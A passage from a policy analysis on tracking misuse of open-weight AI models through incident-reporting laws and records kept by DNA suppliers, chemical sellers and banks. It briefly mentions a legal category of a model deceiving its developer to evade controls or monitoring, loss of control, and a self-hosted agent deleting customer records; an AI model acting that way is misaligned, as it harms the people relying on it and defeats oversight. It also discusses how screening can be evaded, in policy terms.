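Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps, because developers may know about incidents that never reach the news. The table is based mainly on Mengesha and colleagues and on Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The New York deadline and revenue threshold are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

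| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
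| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

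California's definition fits closed models better than open ones. It covers four kinds of event:

- **Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that leads to death or injury.** This would seldom apply to open weights, since the developer has let everyone download them.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This could include a mass-casualty attack planned with a downloaded model.
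- **Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.** It is less clear how this applies when somebody other than the developer is running the model.
- **A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.** On a private computer, the developer has no controls or monitoring to get around.

The password thief in the earlier example would not trigger a report under any of these. The EU's definition is broader, since a single death can count, but its reporting duty for general-purpose models covers only those with systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts open models from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. The reporting duty may therefore apply to the most capable open-weight models, but it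 probably doesn't apply to the small image generators people use to make abuse imagery.

Even when a developer files a report, the public may never see it. Mengesha and colleagues say the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

### How a developer would learn of an incident

A reporting deadline has little effect if the developer doesn't know what happened. A company that runs its own closed model can search its usage logs, but it still depends partly on people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

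If a model is self-hosted, its developer would have to hear about an incident from someone else, such as the police, a victim, a journalist, a security company or an inference provider. If an attacker used a derivative model with a different name, the original developer might not recognize the model as its own.

A developer also has a reason not to look hard for incidents, because it only has to report those it finds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to collect information from internal and external sources after release, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the code does not specify how to analyze that information. For open-weight models, a regulator could reasonably expect a developer to follow published research on misuse, check prominent derivatives and give police a contact who can help identify a model.

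These reporting duties mostly do not cover people who modify or host models. The California and New York laws apply to only a few frontier developers, so they would not normally cover a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals or a platform that distributes the result. US platforms must still separately report child sexual abuse imagery. In the EU, a company that uses an open-weight model in a high-risk system may have to report a serious incident as the system's deployer. An inference provider that only runs a systemic-risk model for customers does not have the model provider's reporting duty. Someone who substantially changes a model might count as the provider of a new one, but people who publish uncensored models anonymously are unlikely to file many reports.

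### Why aviation and vaccine reporting work better

Aviation has a much more developed reporting system. Airlines and pilots report aircraft incidents to the US National Transportation Safety Board, and the separate Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential reports. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, following decades of improvements to safety systems and training. Reporting helps people find what needs improving, but it is not the only reason for the decline.

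When an incident involves a self-hosted AI model, regulators may not know which model was involved or how often people use it. By contrast, investigators of an airliner accident normally know the aircraft's model, operator and maintenance history, and a doctor who reports a reaction to a vaccine can usually check which one the patient received. Regulators can also compare the number of these reports with the number of flights or doses.

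People in aviation and medicine also have more reason to cooperate. A pilot may want to keep a colleague from repeating a mistake, whereas a criminal has no wish to explain how a fraud worked. Turri and Dzombak suggest that anonymous submissions could encourage people to report AI incidents, as confidential reporting has done in aviation. For open-weight models, this would probably help most with accidents. A company whose self-hosted AI agent deleted customer records would know which model it had used, and might report the accident if the report could not easily be used against it.

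Mature reporting systems still miss cases, because people do not always file a report even when they know which product was involved. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

### Asking distributors and users to report

Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also suggest that companies offering models for download publish download counts, and that companies running models publish the number of queries or users. These figures could help a government judge whether incidents were rising faster than use, although download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model.

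Reports from users would help less with crime. A victim of a fake video, for example, can describe the harm but usually can't name the model that made it. Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge report incidents. A government could ask victims only for what they know and leave investigators to identify the model.

Cost is a serious objection to a broad system. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that receiving and reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed that. They recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, because too many minor reports can hide the important ones. Others want compulsory reports of every incident and near miss, since harms that look minor individually may be serious together.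 For open-weight models, a narrow start seems better, because a government would learn more about open weights from a few dozen reports in which investigators had identified the model than from a thousand that don't name one.

Incident reports pose a privacy risk when they include details such as a user's prompts or a victim's images, whereas download totals identify nobody. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after their names are removed. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could keep reports confidential and share anonymized findings with other developers. That would protect victims better than publishing every report, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the agency had identified the right model.

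## Records from suppliers and banks an attacker must deal with

An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no usage log, but the model can't supply him with DNA, chemicals or a bank account. If his plan needs any of these, he has to deal with a business that may record his name, order and payment. Any such records exist whether or not he used AI, so a government may be able to get them even when it can't see how he used the model.

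### How DNA companies check orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA online by sending a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule. In principle, someone could order part of a dangerous virus this way. Scientists demonstrated the risk in 2002 by making poliovirus through chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily.

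The software compares each order with "sequences of concern", which help a microbe cause disease or contribute to a toxin's effects. The company also checks the customer. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the British science department (DSIT), tells companies to collect the customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further detail, such as a publication history or the name of the institution's biosafety officer.

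If an order matches a sequence of concern, the company should look for warning signs, such as a customer who refuses to prove their identity, insists on an unusual payment method or can't plausibly explain the order. If staff find any, they should ask more questions. If the answers don't resolve their concerns, they should refuse the order and report it to the Metropolitan Police. The company should keep the details for three years, including the reasons for its decision.

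An implausible explanation for an order is the warning sign most relevant to AI. A novice following a model's instructions may struggle to explain an order that a trained biologist could describe easily, but a model could also help the novice prepare an answer. The guidance does not ask companies to record any details about the use of AI, and no published study seems to have searched DNA companies' records for signs of it.

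### Screening rules in December 2026

The United States adopted a stricter policy on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

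American suppliers will have to report concerns they cannot resolve, and the services that screen sequences for them will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. In Britain, the police should hear only about orders that still look suspicious after the company has questioned the customer. The American system will give the government more evidence, including flags that a supplier might have dismissed too easily, but also many more false alarms.

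The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, they must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Machines already in laboratories are a gap, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace them but doesn't require it, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*.

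A larger gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers. Some suppliers may screen everyone for convenience, but NTI notes that those serving only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The new records may be least complete for the people a government most wants to find, because an attacker acting alone is unlikely to have a federal research grant.

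Congress could close this gap. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar requirements within the state, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that people could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

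British screening is still voluntary. In July 2026 the UK government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), said it aimed to decide within 12 months whether to make the screening guidance law. The government had surveyed companies and users on how widely they followed the guidance, but the report does not give the results. In August, after a change of prime minister, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering a legal duty to check customers and tell the authorities about worrying orders.

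The European Commission included synthesis screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to the American policy group ARI (2026). The Commission published the draft in December 2025, and The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* described the draft as still under debate in July 2026.

National rules have limited reach because customers can order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could still spread, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. The rules would most influence companies with a lot of American business.

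### How well screening works

In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. This doesn't prove that the screening software missed the fragments in every case, because a company may have recognized a sequence and decided that the customer was legitimate. A government relying on the company's records would find only an ordinary order if the software missed the sequence, but it should find a record of the flag and the reason for approval if an employee approved a flagged order.

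AI can also make the sequences harder to recognize. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used freely available protein-design models to redesign 72 proteins of concern. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been dangerous. The study is especially relevant to open-weight models because anyone could download the design tools and run them privately.

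Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* describes how NIST, the American standards agency, sent blinded sets of sequences to developers of screening tools to check whether the tools all met a minimum standard. This kind of test measures the software but not how a company's staff respond to a flag. Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers as well as screening tools. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

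By 2030, Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder that helped pay for Active Site's laboratory trial, aims for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Suppose 80 percent of DNA suppliers screen orders, and each of those flags 90 percent of malicious ones. An attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 72 percent chance of being flagged (0.8 × 0.9). If he tries three, and the results are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will flag him (1 − 0.28^3), but also a 63 percent chance that at least one will ship the order (1 − 0.72^3). Screening at this level would therefore be better at producing evidence than at preventing a determined attacker from obtaining DNA.

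That evidence is useful only if somebody combines it. Esvelt told *Science* that an attacker could divide an order among several suppliers so that none saw the whole sequence. DSIT encourages companies and researchers to develop ways to detect split orders while protecting customers' privacy and trade secrets. A government that received flags from many suppliers might notice the same name twice, but it would still miss any piece that looked harmless on its own.

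Monrad and colleagues want test results kept secret enough that an attacker cannot work out which suppliers would let an order through. But outsiders need some results to judge whether screening works. An agency could publish the average detection rate and give each supplier its own result privately.

### Reports on chemical sales

Sellers of some chemicals also have to watch for suspicious customers. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 covers explosives precursors, ordinary products that people can use to make explosives. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours, even if the sale fell through. For restricted precursors, they must also check a business customer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep that information for 18 months. British law has similar reporting duties, which also cover certain poisons.

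American rules are narrower. Companies must report to the Drug Enforcement Administration suspicious orders of chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and must keep records of regulated sales for two years. As of 2025, federal law imposed no general duty to report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, although shopkeepers could voluntarily report them to the FBI.

After a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, was bombed in May 2025, prosecutors said that an accomplice had sent the bomber a large quantity of an explosives precursor, and that records from an AI chat application showed the bomber researching explosions. Investigators could connect the purchase with AI because of the chat records, not because of anything from the seller. If the bomber had used a self-hosted model, they would have had to find the conversation on his own computer, and the program might not have saved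 it.

Some dangerous materials fall outside these systems. The UK government is reviewing the availability of plants that contain the ingredients of lethal toxins, and will consider whether regulation would be practical and proportionate. Regulation could create records where none exist now, but most would be of purchases by gardeners.

No one appears to have published a search of suspicious chemical transactions for signs of AI use. Sellers would rarely have such signs to report, since customers have no reason to mention where they learned what to buy.

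### Banks' reports on suspicious activity

Banks file far more reports than DNA companies or chemical sellers. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires them to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In each report, the bank identifies the people and accounts involved, gives the amounts and dates, and explains why the activity looked suspicious. Banks must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years. British banks report to the National Crime Agency, and EU banks report to their country's financial intelligence unit.

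FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. They are confidential, and a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one. Police and other agencies can search them, but independent researchers generally can't.

Bank reports are the only one of the three systems that a government is known to have searched for signs of AI. In November 2024 FinCEN announced that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023, particularly reports of fake identity documents that criminals used to get past banks' checks. It asked banks to include the code "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in these reports to help analysts find them.

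A code like this is cheap and others could copy it, but it only works if a bank employee recognizes the fake. An increase in reports could also mean that banks started looking harder after the announcement. Few banks could tell which model made a fake identity document, and they are even less likely to know whether a model wrote the email that persuaded a customer to transfer money. The password thief from the earlier example might appear in a bank's report when he moved stolen money, but the report would probably describe him as an ordinary fraudster.

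| Records | Compulsory? | Who receives reports | Kept for | Published search for AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders, United States | For suppliers to federally funded research, in full from October 2027 | Federal authorities such as the FBI | At least 8 years | None known |
| DNA orders, Britain | No | Metropolitan Police | 3 years | None known |
| Explosives precursors, EU | Yes | National contact points | 18 months for checks on business buyers of restricted precursors | None known |
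| Suspicious bank activity, United States | Yes | FinCEN | 5 years, by the bank | FinCEN's analysis of deepfake reports |

The retention periods affect whether investigators can still find order records when a model's misuse comes to light. If police discover in 2030 that someone used an open-weight model in 2026 to plan an attack, an American supplier certified under the new policy should still have records of any orders that person placed after the supplier was certified, but a British supplier following the guidance may have deleted its records.

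### Why most flags are false alarms

Malicious DNA orders are so rare that even an accurate screen will mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose companies receive a million orders in a year, 20 of them malicious. A screen that catches 90 percent of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others would flag 18 malicious orders and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged order in 280 would be malicious.

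Questioning customers can improve these odds. If follow-up clears 98 percent of the innocent customers but wrongly clears 10 percent of the malicious ones, about 100 false flags and 16 real ones remain. Roughly one in seven would then be real, and the total would be small enough for the police to manage. At an hour per flag, the follow-up would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three full-time employees. According to 王, Esvelt expects the new American policy to add greatly to the workload of institutions' biosafety officers.

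These false alarms are less harmful than those from a watermark detector, because a legitimate scientist can usually explain an order in a few minutes. But a company that sees hundreds of false alarms for every real one may start approving flagged orders without checking them. Secret test orders would help keep staff alert and would show how often they approved an order they should have stopped.

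Even a confirmed malicious order does not show whether the customer used AI, or which model, because the customer might have copied the sequence from a public database. If a model designed the sequence, a watermark might help. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that marks AI-generated protein sequences and structures without degrading the protein's function. A supplier that could read the mark would know that the sequence came from a participating model. But as with text watermarks, someone running an open-weight model may be able to leave out the marking software, so an unmarked sequence would not be evidence that a person designed it.

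### What a trend could show

A government may learn something from changes in these records over time, even if it does not identify the model used in each case. Supplier records can help estimate the number of attempts, which human trials cannot. If open-weight models were encouraging untrained people to attempt biological attacks, suppliers should see more suspicious orders from customers who could not explain what they were buying, even if every attempt failed.

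The number of flags alone would be a poor measure. In the earlier example, suppose malicious orders doubled from 20 to 40.

| What the government counts | Before | After | Increase | Typical difference between two years by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 5,018 | 5,036 | 18 | About 100 |
| Flags left after follow-up | 116 | 132 | 16 | About 15 |
| Cases that investigators confirm | 16 | 32 | 16 | About 6 |

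The doubling would be invisible in the total and hard to distinguish from chance after follow-up. It would become clear only if investigators worked out which of the remaining cases were real. A government that wants supplier records to warn it of attacks therefore needs to pay for investigations as well as collect flags.

The American records will also change for reasons unrelated to AI. As the new policy takes effect, more suppliers will screen and report orders, so the number of flagged orders will probably rise through 2027 even if the number of attackers stays the same. To correct for this, analysts could track a fixed group of suppliers that already screened orders in 2026 and divide the group's confirmed cases by its total orders.

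Linking a rise in attempts to an open release would require a further comparison. Suppose confirmed attempts by untrained people rose from 10 to 30 in the year after a release, while attempts by trained biologists rose from 20 to 24. If attempts by untrained people had also risen by 20 percent, there would have been 12, which leaves 18 to explain. A model that mainly helps novices could explain them, but so could news coverage of AI and biological weapons, which could give people the idea without helping them carry it out.

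The lag between closed and open models can also help show whether open weights caused a rise in attempts. If attempts rose as soon as a closed model gained a biological skill, before any open-weight model had it, open weights could not be the cause. A rise that began only after the release of an open-weight model with that skill would point more strongly to that model. This comparison gets harder as the lag shortens. With only two months between the releases, and perhaps weeks between a person's first conversation with a model and first order, the effects of the two releases could easily overlap.

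Investigators could test the explanation by examining the customers in the confirmed cases. With legal authority, they could ask closed-model companies whether these people had used their services, and search any seized computers for local models. Finding the same uncensored model on ten computers would be much better evidence than a rise in cases. No rise would be mildly reassuring, provided that the tests showed suppliers were catching most malicious orders.

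### Attacks that need few purchases

Supplier records are much less useful against hacking. Attackers need computers, internet connections and sometimes web addresses or rented servers, but millions of other people buy the same things, so few of these purchases would look suspicious before an attack. Attackers can also steal what they need. The group behind LAMEHUG, for example, sent its emails from a hijacked account. Cloud companies' identity records might help to trace a rented server once police have a suspect.

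Banks may see the proceeds of a hacking crime, such as a ransom payment or a transfer from a victim's account, but only after the attack. Espionage may involve no payment that a victim's bank could notice, and a group that only wants to damage a network collects no money.

Making sexual images leaves even fewer records, since it requires no special purchases. A bank might notice payments if someone sold the images or blackmailed a victim with them, but not if he made them for himself or sent them to classmates. A government that relied on supplier records would therefore miss much of the best-documented misuse of open-weight models.

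### Whether to control supplies instead of weights

Some people argue that governments should control dangerous materials rather than model weights. NTIA leaned this way in 2024, when it wrote that in many cases the most effective risk reduction would happen "downstream of the model weights". It suggested that restricting physical materials might be appropriate if open models helped people create dangerous objects.

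A government can't recall published weights, but it can still require companies to check future orders of dangerous materials. These checks work whether the customer got help from an open-weight model, a closed model or a textbook, and wherever the model's developer is based. They also don't burden the many people who use open-weight models for lawful purposes that don't require such materials.

The proposal to make DNA screening compulsory has broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June open letter calling for it. AI companies have an interest in rules that fall on another industry, but leaders of synthetic DNA companies signed too. NTI says responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip the checks,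 which gives them a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone.

Controls on supplies are weak as a full replacement for controls on models. They do little about hacking or abusive images, and even in biology they cover only some routes to a weapon. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by governments and by AI developers and distributors could contribute to an attack, which suggests that prevention should not depend on any single stage.

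The value of supplier screening depends partly on whether AI also helps people get past it. Suppose that without AI a novice has a 1 percent chance of acquiring the necessary skills and a 10 percent chance of obtaining the materials, or 1 in 1,000 overall. If a model tripled the chance of acquiring the skills, the overall chance would rise to 3 in 1,000, and better screening that halved the chance of obtaining the materials would lower it to 1.5 in 1,000. But if the model also doubled the novice's chance of getting past the improved screening, the overall chance would return to 3 in 1,000. The protein-design study is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though it also showed that developers can update screening software much more easily than anyone can withdraw a published model.

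In biology, extending screening to private customers first makes sense because it would reduce the risk even if open-weight models added very little to it. This is a weaker reason to ignore the weights of a model that tests show to be exceptionally dangerous, since the gaps in screening will take years to close and publication can't be undone. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in an epidemic even if no supplier had noticed anything wrong.
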